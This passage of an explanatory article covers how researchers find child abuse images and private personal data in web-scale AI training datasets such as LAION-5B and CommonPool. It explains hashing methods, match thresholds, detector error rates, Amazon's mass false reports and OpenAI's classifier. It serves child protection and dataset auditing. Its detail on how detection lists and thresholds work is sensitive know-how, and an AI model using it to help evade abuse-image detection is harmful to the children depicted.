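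LAION does not say how many of the 399 it confirmed. Human Rights Watch treats a recognisable child's face as personal data even without a name beside it, while LAION may have counted only pictures that came with names, places or similar details. Their totals are also hard to compare because LAION counts links, whereas Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) counts the children in the pictures, 362 of them Australian and 358 Brazilian.

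Human Rights Watch connects these finds to sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures of real people. At least 85 girls in Brazil and about 50 in Melbourne reported that someone had made such pictures of them. The perpetrators started from photographs on the girls' social media profiles, so these cases do not show that being in LAION-5B harmed the girls. The group argues more broadly that training on photographs of real children makes a model better at producing convincing pictures of any child.

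### What a random sample of CommonPool contained

None of the searches described so far can support an estimate for a whole dataset, because the researchers looked where they expected to find something. For their audit of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues instead downloaded the dataset's smallest official version in April 2025, a random selection of 12.8 million of its 12.8 billion samples. Each item in that selection represents about a thousand in the full dataset, within a margin of error that they could calculate.

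The researchers used software to read any text inside the pictures, then searched this text and the captions for keywords, names and number patterns typical of personal information. The software raised many false alarms, such as random digits mistaken for account numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, US social security numbers, passports and birth certificates. They do not give a total for these documents. It was difficult to trace where a document came from, even when it named its owner. A military document with a social security number had first appeared on a social media account in its owner's name, but the copy in CommonPool came from an image-hosting site. If the owner had deleted the original post, the copy on the hosting site would have stayed up.

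The pictures of children included passports, birth certificates and a photograph of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. Such pictures often came from news articles and blogs, and the parents may well have agreed to their publication. The team also checked 52 websites whose operators had joined certification schemes under the American law on children's online privacy. The sample contained 315 pictures from these sites, which suggests that all of CommonPool contains between 272,000 and 358,000. Only 14 of the 315 showed a child's face, so most of the pictures in that estimate are not of children.

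Public datasets also contain private medical images. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) is a case study of pregnancy ultrasounds. The researchers consider the scans so sensitive that they promised not to share their own collection, and to delete it and the models trained on it when the project ends.

The firmest number in the CommonPool audit is the 168 résumés that Hong and colleagues matched to people online. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Discarding illegible documents, obvious fakes and pictures of other things left 805. The researchers then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year.

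Multiplying that number by a thousand gives an estimate of 168,000 résumés of real, findable people in the full dataset. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 136,000 to 200,000, which the researchers made wider than usual because they were calculating several estimates at once. Their headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of that interval. Even the upper end is probably too low, because the keyword search missed some résumés and many people have no public profile to match.

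The same design would not produce a count of non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of adults. A stranger can check a résumé against a LinkedIn page in a few minutes, but no public page shows whether a woman agreed to have a nude picture of her published.

Many of the 168 people may have published their résumés themselves to attract employers. Most of the résumés give contact details, and some mention a disability, a criminal record or a religion, which an applicant might want to share with an employer but not with the public. Some also contain information about other people, such as referees' phone numbers, a father's name or children's dates of birth. Even if an applicant posted her own résumé, that is not evidence that these other people agreed.

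## How can known abuse images be found among billions of links?

Viewing CSAM is a crime in most countries, so researchers generally can't use the simplest way to search a dataset, which is to look at the pictures. The IWF's *All-time hash data* describes the Interpol Baseline, a shared set of criteria for material that is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. According to 404 Media, viewing, searching for or possessing CSAM is a federal crime in the United States, and most institutions have no exemption.

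Only a few people may lawfully view suspected abuse images. Canadian law makes exceptions for research, so some American researchers ask C3P to verify their data. An agreement with British prosecutors allows IWF staff to download, view and keep abuse images for their work. Two forensic researchers at Purdue University have law-enforcement status and do this work in a secured room inside a police facility. Everyone else has to use software to pick out suspicious entries without viewing the images, and a hotline then decides what they show.

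This limits what researchers can know about their own data. *Evaluation without Generation* states that its researchers never possessed or accessed CSAM. But they could not lawfully check by eye what Thorn's software had left in their collection of adult images, so that assurance depends on the software's accuracy.

### Exact fingerprints

Most searches compare files with a hotline's list of hashes, which are fingerprints computed from known abuse images. Someone with access to the list can hash their own files and check for matches without opening a picture.

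A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in the file changes. Altering a single pixel is enough, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Two files with the same cryptographic hash are, for practical purposes, certain to be identical, so a match is very strong evidence. But exact matching misses the many copies that websites have shrunk or recompressed to make pages load faster.

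### Fingerprints that survive small changes

A perceptual hash stays similar when the picture changes slightly. In a simple example from Ofcom, the software turns a photograph grey, shrinks it and divides it into a grid of five by five squares. It writes 1 for each square whose average brightness is above the average for the whole picture and 0 for each square whose average is below it. The resulting row of 25 digits is the hash. Saving the photograph at lower quality barely affects the average brightness of a square, so most of the digits stay the same.

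PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, is a more elaborate version of this idea. Microsoft has disclosed only its outline, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs the likely steps. The software turns the picture grey, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it records four numbers that describe how sharply the brightness rises and falls from side to side and from top to bottom. The fingerprint is therefore 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255.

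To compare two PhotoDNA fingerprints, software usually subtracts each number from its counterpart, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The resulting distance is zero for identical fingerprints and grows as they diverge. The user chooses a threshold and treats any smaller distance as a match. Steinebach knows of no official threshold.

PDQ, which Meta released as open-source software in 2019, uses waves instead of squares. According to documentation for one version on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, it first reduces the picture to 64 by 64 grey pixels and describes it as a sum of waves of light and dark, some broad and some fine. It keeps the 256 broadest waves and discards the rest, which carry fine detail. The fingerprint has a 1 for each wave stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others. The distance between two fingerprints is the number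 of positions at which their digits differ, and the recommended threshold for a match is 31 out of 256.

Both methods compare the layout of pictures without recognising what they show. As Ofcom puts it, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. A hotline that has listed one photograph of a child's abuse therefore needs a separate entry for another of the same abuse taken from a different angle.

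### Choosing a threshold

Suppose that a perceptual hash produces only 16 digits, and that a hotline has listed the first of these two pictures:

| Picture | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| On the hotline's list | 1100 1010 0111 0001 |
| Found in a dataset | 1100 1000 0111 0011 |

The fingerprints differ at two positions, the seventh and the fifteenth. The software reports a match if the threshold is two, but not if it is one. The fingerprints alone don't show whether the second picture is a resized copy of the first or an unrelated photograph with a similar layout.

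The threshold also determines how often unrelated pictures match by chance. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared about 50 million pairs of different photographs. With most of the methods tested, the fingerprints differed in about half their digits on average, as they would if each digit were decided by a coin toss. If 16-digit fingerprints were random in this way, all 65,536 possible fingerprints would be equally likely. Of these, 17 lie within one digit of any given fingerprint, 137 within two and 697 within three.

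| Threshold | Result for the pair above | Chance that two unrelated pictures match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No match | 1 in 3,855 |
| 2 | Match | 1 in 478 |
| 3 | Match | 1 in 94 |

A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. At any of these thresholds, a 16-digit fingerprint would be useless for checking pictures against a list of a million images, because almost every picture would match something on the list.

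Longer fingerprints solve much of this problem. PDQ's threshold of 31 out of 256 allows about the same proportion of differing digits as two out of 16, but on the coin-toss assumption, the chance that two unrelated pictures match is less than one in 10<sup>36</sup>. The true chance is higher because many photographs share patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Still, McKeown and Buchanan found that the proportion of digits that differ between unrelated pictures in PDQ clusters tightly around one half, which keeps chance matches rare. They could not run the same test on PhotoDNA, the standard tool for finding CSAM, because access to it is restricted.

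The best threshold depends on what happens after a match. If a hotline analyst checks each match, a false one wastes a little of the analyst's time. But a false match could lead to an accusation against an innocent person if a company reports its users to the police without checking.

### The Stanford search

Thiel combined both kinds of hashing with two methods that don't depend on a list. His team began in September 2023, after an outsider reported possible abuse imagery in LAION-5B and could not get anyone to act. Thiel told Hendrix that the team ran that first sample through PhotoDNA and found no matches, but that the attempt led them to work out how to search the dataset properly.

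Microsoft's online PhotoDNA service accepts five queries a second by default. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion links would take 37 years, so the team concentrated on entries with high unsafe scores on LAION's scale from 0 to 1. This meant missing any abuse image that the scoring software had wrongly rated as harmless.

Curators can also narrow a search by website. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of CommonPool, found that about 1 per cent of samples came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as pornographic or otherwise unsuitable for work. Curators can identify these samples from their web addresses, without downloading the pictures. But according to the Stanford Internet Observatory, some of the abuse images in LAION-5B came from mainstream social media, and this method would miss those.

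Thiel's team then sent the selected links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched each picture and checked its fingerprint against those of known abuse images. The researchers recorded which links had matched, so they could get strong evidence without downloading the pictures. But PhotoDNA can't recognise an image that no hotline has catalogued, or check one whose link is dead.

The researchers passed the matching links to C3P, whose analysts could open them. The analysts discarded false matches, sorted the rest by type of abuse and marked pictures in which they could not judge the person's age. Thiel wanted this done early because the next stage was to search for pictures resembling those already found, and any false match left among them would have distorted the results.

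Human review has limits too. IWF assessors report in *All-time hash data* that they sometimes cannot tell an older teenager's age from a picture. To confirm that such a picture shows a child, they may need information about identified victims from a British government database.

To find pictures similar to the confirmed ones, the team used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent pictures. CLIP, the model that scored how well captions matched pictures, had produced one for each picture when LAION built the dataset. The numbers work like coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions, where pictures of similar subjects lie close together. LAION discarded the pictures afterwards, according to its *Questions, answered*, but the embeddings remained available. The researchers could therefore look up a confirmed abuse image's nearest neighbours, the entries closest to it on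 this map, without opening any of them.

MediaPost reports that in one segment of LAION-5B, the researchers started from 27 PhotoDNA matches and found 2,773 neighbours, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, or about one in 22, compared with one validated link for every six million in the whole dataset.

The nearest-neighbour search could find entries that the unsafe score had missed. It could also connect two photographs of the same scene from different angles, which have different fingerprints but may have similar embeddings. But it has to start from a confirmed abuse image, so it may miss abuse images that look nothing like those already found. Having an embedding close to that of a confirmed image is also weak evidence by itself. The other 1,866 live neighbours matched nothing in PhotoDNA's database and could have been legal pornography or abuse images that no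 hotline had seen.

The team ran Thorn's classifier in a temporary cloud environment on pictures that PhotoDNA had not matched, and sent the links with the highest scores to C3P. This was the only automated method that directly tested whether an uncatalogued picture looked like abuse. However, a high score is only an estimate, and the team did not send lower-scoring pictures for review, so any abuse images among them would have remained undetected.

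Thiel describes cryptographic matching as the last layer. NCMEC gave the team access to its cryptographic hashes of known abuse files, and LAION's data already included hashes of the same kind. The researchers could compare the two sets without downloading any images, so they could in principle identify a known file even after its link had stopped working. Thiel called the method "not the most desirable way to do it" because it misses altered copies, but with so many entries to check, it still found a number of known images.

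The Stanford search used only lists of child abuse images, but hash matching could also find some adult NCII. Ofcom describes a database called StopNCII, to which people can submit hashes of their own intimate pictures. An entry records an objection to the picture's circulation, so a curator who found a match would not have to guess about consent.

### Why links are harder to check than files

A company that stores its training pictures can run these checks on files that do not change, and repeat them whenever a hotline adds to its list. An auditor working from a table of links usually has to fetch each picture again from someone else's server.

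In the nearest-neighbour search, 819 of the 2,773 links were dead. Links to abuse images can disappear within days once a hotline knows about them. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, websites took an average of 2.6 days to remove an image or video after NCMEC notified them. The IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* describes a list of web addresses that show abuse images or lead to them. Staff check the list daily and remove addresses that no longer do. In 2025 the IWF added an average of 1,212 addresses a day, and the list held an average of 6,923. Dividing the second number by the first suggests that an address typically stayed on the list for about six days.

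The live links that Thiel found had lasted much longer. LAION-5B contains nothing from after September 2022, so these links had been online for about a year or more. They probably lasted because nobody had reported those particular copies, even if a hotline already knew the pictures. An audit of live links therefore tends to find copies that hotlines overlooked and to miss those they had already dealt with.

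The file behind a working link can also change. A website may replace a picture with a removal notice, or someone may buy a lapsed web address and put something else there. An auditor would then check a picture that the developer never trained on.

Following research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues into how attackers could tamper with datasets, LAION computed cryptographic hashes of the dataset's original pictures in March 2023 so that developers could detect later changes. A developer who downloads a picture can compute its hash and discard the picture if the hash differs from LAION's record. LAION later used the same hashes to search for abuse files. If it had also computed perceptual hashes, it could have looked for altered copies too.

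Nobody can convert one kind of fingerprint into another without the original file. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* reports that, for this reason, NCMEC and Thorn had to reprocess more than 220,000 known abuse videos to make them usable in Google's and Meta's systems.

Searching is therefore easiest while the curator still has the pictures. LAION filtered its pictures for illegal material with its own software, without using hotlines' hash lists. Thiel told Hendrix that with a child-safety organisation's help, LAION could have removed "100% of all known samples" at that stage. That is optimistic, since perceptual hashing misses some altered copies, but LAION could have checked every picture it downloaded, before any links stopped working.

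### Who may use the lists

Hotlines share hash lists only with organisations they have approved. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 online service providers that had chosen to use them. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list. US law (*18 U.S.C. § 2258C*) allows NCMEC to give hashes to providers for the "sole and exclusive purpose" of letting them stop the online sexual exploitation of children.

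More than 2,000 companies are registered to send reports to NCMEC, so fewer than one in 25 receives NCMEC's list directly. Others may use a service that does the matching for them, as Thiel's team did with PhotoDNA. NCMEC's hash-sharing platform carries both cryptographic and PhotoDNA fingerprints, according to Stella Polaris' *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform*.

The IWF's list had more than 3.2 million hashes at the end of 2025. It is available to IWF members, and 54 of the more than 200 members subscribed to it that year. The IWF's *Hash List Global Deployment Audit* requires licence holders to declare where they store the list and in which products and countries they use it. The IWF also lets safety-technology companies that have their own type of fingerprint compute fingerprints from the abuse images in a secure environment, without taking copies away.

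AI developers can also apply for access to the list. The IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers* recommends using it to keep known abuse images out of training data, and Stability AI announced that it had gained access by joining the IWF. Smaller organisations may find access harder to get. Ofcom notes that a list may cost money, that applicants may have to meet conditions, and that the list's owner may not want to be associated with them. But LAION, a non-profit with limited resources, obtained lists from both the IWF and C3P for its search in 2024.

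The lists are not public because publishing them would help people who want to share abuse images. Someone with a list and the matching software could check whether a picture would be flagged before sharing it. Anyone with a dataset that pairs links with cryptographic hashes could also use a public list of those hashes to find abuse images.

Publishing perceptual hashes might harm the victims more directly. Researchers have used machine learning to reconstruct rough likenesses of the original pictures from their hashes. Steinebach questions how much of a likeness comes from the hash and how much from the pictures used to train the reconstruction software, but the risk is still a reason for caution when the originals show children being abused.

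Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to find. If a hotline lists a harmless picture by accident, every company using the list will treat it as abuse. A company that has only the fingerprint cannot check the original picture. Repeated human review makes such errors less likely, but outsiders have to trust that the hotline does it well.

Ofcom describes a similar conflict over the matching software, which is harder to attack when its workings are secret but easier to improve when outsiders can test it. Meta published PDQ's code, so anyone can measure how it performs on ordinary photographs, but few people outside hotlines and law enforcement have lawful access to real abuse images to test it on.

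## How often are the detectors wrong, and what do they miss?

A detector's recall is the share of abuse images that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged images that show abuse. Abuse images are so rare in web-scale datasets that a detector can have very low precision even if it catches nearly all of them and wrongly flags only a tiny share of harmless images.

### The arithmetic of rare images

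If a dataset of 5 billion pictures contains 1,000 that show child abuse, a detector that catches 99 per cent of the abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless picture in a million will flag 990 abuse images and about 5,000 harmless pictures. Its precision is then about 17 per cent. If it wrongly flags one harmless picture in 10,000, it still classifies 99.99 per cent of them correctly, but the false flags rise to about 500,000 and precision falls to 0.2 per cent.

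Let p be the share of pictures that show abuse, r the recall, and f the share of harmless pictures that the detector wrongly flags. Then:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When harmful pictures are very rare, the share of flags that are false depends almost entirely on how the detector's false-positive rate compares with the share of pictures that are harmful. Here one picture in 5 million is harmful, so about half the flags will be false even if the detector wrongly flags only one harmless picture in 5 million. Catching 100 per cent of the harmful pictures instead of 99 per cent would add only ten true flags.

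The same detector performs far better where abuse images are less rare. The table assumes 99 per cent recall in every row. The second row uses the approximate size of the part of LAION-5B that Thiel searched, and the third uses the size of NudeNet and the number of images C3P found there.

| Pictures searched | Abuse images among them | Precision, one false alarm per million | Precision, one false alarm per 10,000 |
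|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1,000 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 32 million | 1,000 | 97% | 24% |
| 700,000 | 680 | 99.9% | 91% |

This is a good reason to narrow a search before running the detector, as Thiel did. But the table overstates the benefit, because it uses the same false-alarm rate for broad and narrow searches. A detector will seldom mistake a landscape for child abuse, but it may well mistake legal pornography for it, and a collection chosen for nudity contains much more legal pornography.

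Another remedy is to require two detectors to agree. If each wrongly flags one harmless picture in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only one harmless picture in 100 million. That would leave about 50 false flags among 5 billion pictures and raise precision to 95 per cent. In practice, detectors often make mistakes on the same pictures, so the gain is smaller.

If a detector wrongly flags one picture in 10,000, a curator who deletes every flagged picture from a set of 5 billion loses about 500,000 by mistake, or 0.01 per cent, which is too small a loss to notice. Having people check those 500,000 pictures for ten seconds each would take about 1,400 hours of distressing work. A company that reports every flag without checking it passes that work on to a hotline.

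Missed images are harder to count than false alarms, because reviewers normally see only what the detector flagged. Suppose a detector's recall was 85 per cent, meaning it caught 850 of the 1,000 abuse images in a dataset of about 5 billion. The 150 it missed would make up about one in 33 million of the unflagged images, so reviewers would have to check about 33 million to expect to find one. Curators therefore have to estimate recall from a test on another collection.

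### Amazon's million reports

In 2025 Amazon scanned what it describes as billions of publicly available items before using them to train its AI models. It flagged 1,098,047 of them as possible CSAM, removed them all and reported them to NCMEC.

NCMEC told Amazon that the reports were "inactionable", according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg story published in The Star. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, told Bloomberg that they contained hardly any information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company had obtained the data from external sources and did not have the details investigators needed.

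By then many people had misunderstood what Amazon was reporting. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". It cited the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC had received in six months, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. About 380,000 of them came from Amazon, none of which concerned AI-generated pictures. The newspaper published a correction the next day, saying that the total also included attempts to create such material, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that this still misdescribed most of the reports. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

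The reporting form made this mistake easy. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026), the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn objected that the form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI". Under NCMEC's technical instructions, the box meant a file believed to be AI-generated. But companies also ticked it when they found old abuse images in training data, or when a user typed a request for abuse images or uploaded a known image along with a request. NCMEC had told her and her colleagues about this ambiguity roughly a year earlier. She asked for a form that let companies state what part AI had played.

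NCMEC answered that it was already modernising its systems, which would take several years, but that a better form would not help if companies left it empty. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash. Both sides have a point, since Amazon could have explained everything in two sentences in the form's free-text box, and NCMEC could have told the public that it did not know what most of the reports were about.

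Pfefferkorn's letter also contained a second misunderstanding. She first wrote that all 380,000 reports were matches to known abuse images, because Amazon had said it found them by comparing files with a database of such images. But Amazon had also told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives. She addressed this in an update the next day, reporting that NCMEC had only just learned of it too.

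In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that human reviewers had found 99.60 per cent of the reports to be false positives. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 items as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. It also gave NCMEC the web addresses it could find for the confirmed items, although its spokesperson had said in January that it lacked such details.

Amazon's precision was therefore 0.4 per cent, close to the worse of the two results for 5 billion pictures in the table. Amazon has not said how many billion items it scanned. If it scanned 5 billion, it wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 4,600 and found one confirmed abuse image in every 1.1 million items. Even with that low false-alarm rate, it produced 250 flags for each confirmed abuse image.

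A loose threshold, which catches more altered copies, was a sensible choice for cleaning training data, because a company with billions of items can easily spare a million harmless ones. Amazon's mistake was to send the same flags to a hotline unchecked. Its photo storage service, Amazon Photos, already has people check each match, and it reported 21,437 images in 2025. American law also encourages companies to report too much, because it obliges them to report abuse images they discover and severely penalizes reporting too little.

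Nobody outside Amazon has confirmed the figure of 4,376, and NCMEC could hardly have done so because Amazon's reports contained no files or hashes. Amazon does not explain how its staff reviewed more than a million items, and the company benefits from a low number. But it had admitted to a high rate of false positives before the review, and an error of this size is what one would calculate for a loose threshold. NCMEC's count of training-data reports for 2025 is more than 12,000 without Amazon's. If the figure is right, Amazon's finds would raise that count by about a third instead of multiplying it ninety-fold.

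The PixelProse team removed 92 PhotoDNA matches from its dataset but suspected they were false alarms. That looks more plausible given the case above, in which a large company found that 249 in every 250 of its own matches were wrong. It is still a guess, because the PixelProse team may have used a much stricter matching threshold than the company did.

According to The Star, Google and OpenAI also found potential abuse images in training data and reported them. Anthropic said it searches its data but has not reported any such material from it, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. McNulty said companies other than Amazon had sent "really, really small volumes" of AI-related reports, and that these had enough detail to act on. Her description of the volume is hard to reconcile with more than 12,000 reports, unless she was comparing them with Amazon's million.

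### Pictures on no hash list

Amazon's tool looked only for known images. To find an abuse image that no hotline has catalogued, a curator needs a classifier. Developers train this model on many pictures that people have labelled, for example as child abuse, legal pornography or neither, adjusting it until its outputs mostly match the labels. It can then score pictures that were not in that set.

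The moderation company Hive offers a classifier with Thorn. It first turns a picture into an embedding, the list of numbers described in the last section. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, Hive then deletes the picture and classifies the embedding, so that it never stores abuse images. The customer gets three scores that add up to 1, for pornography, CSAM and everything else.

The CSAM model learned from a collection in which abuse images were common, so its scores can overstate the chance that a picture shows abuse when such images are rare. In a dataset where one picture in 5 million shows abuse, most pictures with a score of 0.98 could be innocent. It is safer to use the scores to decide which pictures people should check first. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that Google's classifier, the Content Safety API, gives each file a priority for review.

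Training a model to detect child sexual abuse images requires thousands of them, and almost nobody may lawfully possess them. Developers can work with an organisation that already holds such images. OpenAI trained its classifier on material from past cases with NCMEC's help, and others have used the British government's Child Abuse Image Database. A developer without such a partner can train one model to recognise nudity and another to estimate age, both on legal pictures, and flag images that appear to show a naked child. But this combination will miss abuse that involves no nudity and flag family photographs of toddlers in the bath.

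Few organisations can get this kind of access, so there is little competition or outside scrutiny. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images. Thorn's and Google's account for nearly all the use that platforms disclose. The first independent public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online covered five British prototypes, which the government had funded for use with encrypted messages (*Towards a framework for evaluating CSAM prevention and detection*). Because it concerned private messaging, it reveals little about how a classifier would perform on billions of pictures from the web.

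The law also limits how developers can test their own safeguards. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) notes that in the United States it is illegal to use CSAM to probe an AI model for weaknesses, even if the material is simulated. At the time, OpenAI was checking users' uploads with Thorn's classifier.

### Telling seventeen from nineteen

A person becomes a legal adult on their eighteenth birthday without any visible change in appearance. A classifier can learn to recognise a small child from the proportions of the face and body. By the late teens most of those differences have gone, and people of the same age differ from one another more than the average seventeen-year-old differs from the average nineteen-year-old. Lighting, make-up and low image quality make age even harder to judge.

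Suppose that about two-thirds of a program's age estimates fall within three years of the truth. If its errors follow a bell curve, it will classify 37 per cent of people who have just turned 17 as adults and 9 per cent of 22-year-olds as under 18. In a collection with 1,000 pictures of 22-year-olds and one of a child who has just turned 17, the software would flag about 91 adults and have a 63 per cent chance of flagging the child.

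A cautious curator could discard every sexual picture of a person who looks younger than 25. The same software would then miss fewer than one in 200 seventeen-year-olds, but would discard 84 per cent of the pictures of 22-year-olds. That may be acceptable to a curator who would be glad to remove the pornography anyway, but the cutoff would be useless for deciding what to report to a hotline.

More training data would not fully solve this, because people have to label it, and even the IWF's assessors are sometimes unsure whether older teenagers are under eighteen. If the labels for people near eighteen are partly guesses, a classifier learns to reproduce those guesses. It may also learn to treat a slight build or a particular hairstyle as a sign of youth, and then misjudge adults who look young and teenagers who look old.

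### OpenAI's classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with a model card, a document describing how the developers built and tested the model and where it performs badly. No developer of a CSAM classifier had published a model card before. Vetted organisations can use the classifier for free. It gives one score for how likely a picture is to be CSAM and a separate signal for whether the picture may be AI-generated.

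In one of OpenAI's two tests, an offline evaluation, the classifier scored a fixed collection of pictures whose correct labels were known. The testers could measure recall because they knew how many abuse images the collection contained. But they also chose how many harmless pictures to include, and changing that number could produce almost any precision. According to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, which makes free moderation software, the card warns that precision on such a collection can differ greatly from precision on live traffic.

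The live evaluation used pictures that people had uploaded to OpenAI's services. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer of them than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abuse images, and that a flagged picture would be about twice as likely to show abuse (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). The second improvement follows from the first, because a tool that finds the same number of abuse images with 52 flags instead of 100 is 100/52, or about 1.9, times as precise.

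Doubling the precision saves work for the people who review the flags, but precision is still very low. Recall remains unknown because reviewers could confirm only what at least one of the tools had flagged. An abuse image that both tools missed would not appear in the comparison.

Three companies that tried the classifier early also reported results, but each used a different measure, so the figures are not comparable. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is the precision for only the pictures that the classifier was surest about. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led the company to ban a user, but that figure depends on its rules for banning as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit measured 90 per cent recall for drawings and animations that sexualise children.

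The offline results show a more serious weakness. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups on the card. A curator who relied on it to clean a dataset would leave in about 39 per cent of the abuse images of Black children, two and a half to four times the share left in for the other groups.

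The gap may be larger or smaller outside the test collection, because the tags use American racial categories, which describe physical appearance only loosely, and OpenAI relied on collections that other organisations had assembled. But the gap is unlikely to be unique to OpenAI. Researchers at the University of Bristol found that existing detection tools often perform worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds, according to Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*. Rodriguez and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers are better or worse, because their makers do not publish such figures.

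They praise OpenAI for disclosing the racial gap and say that it should now investigate the causes and show improvement. Their assessment is less independent than it may appear, because one of them, Camille François, works with ROOST, whose moderation software OpenAI chose as a launch partner for the classifier. But they criticize the gap plainly, and the argument for publishing such figures does not depend on who makes it.

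ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. The classifier can therefore fail on images of babies, whom nobody would mistake for adults. The card also calls for independent tests that compare different detectors on the same material, and ROOST has begun its own research into their accuracy.

These results may not all hold on a crawled dataset. The classifier should still rank abuse images above harmless ones at least partly as well, because it learned from photographs of real cases, many of which have also circulated on the web. Its recall could be lower on the small, heavily compressed and watermarked copies that crawlers collect, or higher if the live uploads include more unusual material than the crawled data. Finding out would require a test on crawled pictures.

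Precision will not carry over, because it depends on how common abuse images are. Suppose that one in 10,000 pictures passing through fal showed abuse, and that 72 per cent of the flags were correct. If the same classifier, at the same setting and with the same error rates, searched a dataset in which one picture in 5 million showed abuse, only about 0.5 per cent of its flags would be correct. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, but any realistic value gives a steep fall, because people deliberately upload abuse images to services that generate or edit pictures, whereas a crawler picks them up by accident.

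Curators may also have trouble getting access to the classifier. According to ROOST, an organisation must have a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC before it can use it. That is a reasonable condition for a platform with a safety team, but a university group that publishes a dataset may not be able to meet it.

### Why no classifier can detect consent

A better classifier would find more images of abused children, but not more images of adults who had refused consent, because a picture doesn't show whether an adult consented.

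Hive's classifier has no category for consent. Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference* lists three scores, for pornography, CSAM and other material. Adding a fourth for consent would not help, because a classifier computes its score from the picture alone. If a woman publishes a nude photograph of herself and later withdraws her permission, the file stays the same, so a score that was correct before would stay the same and become wrong.

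Even with unlimited training data, a classifier could learn only how often pictures of a certain kind are non-consensual. If 20 per cent of the bedroom selfies in its training data had been leaked, its best possible estimate for a typical bedroom selfie would be a 20 per cent chance that it was leaked. That estimate may be accurate for the group, but it doesn't show whether the person in a particular picture agreed.

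Classifiers for child abuse images work to some extent because young children look different from adults. They get worse as the people depicted approach eighteen, because age becomes harder to see. Consent, like age, is a fact about the person rather than the picture, but there is no group of adults for whom it is reliably visible.

Some pictures come with clues that the person shown did not consent. The voyeuristic photographs that Prabhu and Birhane found in ImageNet were recognisable from the camera angle, and an uploader may boast in a caption that the picture shows a former girlfriend. Software that reads captions and web pages along with pictures could use such clues to find suspicious entries. But producers of staged pornography write similar captions because the pretence attracts viewers, and a leaked picture may have no caption. The clues can therefore justify a closer look at a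 picture, but their absence is no evidence that the person shown agreed.

Developers can avoid having to judge consent for sexual pictures by discarding them all. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says the video-generation company uses hash matching, child-safety classifiers and moderation by language models to avoid training on sexual content involving minors or adults. Such a filter only has to recognise sexual content, which is visible in the picture. It discards both leaked pictures and those that performers willingly sold, though it misses some of each. It also leaves in non-sexual pictures, whether or not the people in them consented, such as the one of the woman at the running club's dinner who had told her employer she was ill.

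## What did cleaning the datasets achieve?

LAION tried to filter out child abuse images before it published its datasets. When it withdrew LAION-5B, it pointed to a procedure that *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021) had described for an earlier, smaller dataset.

The software used CLIP to compare each picture with a list of words for kinds of image, such as "selfie" or "landscape". Some of the words were sexual. If the two best-fitting words were both sexual, the software tagged the picture as explicit, and if only one was, it tagged the picture as unsure. It then dropped any picture with either tag if the caption mentioned children or teenagers, or if CLIP matched the picture with words for young people. Many of the dropped pictures were harmless, which LAION accepted because the web had plenty more.

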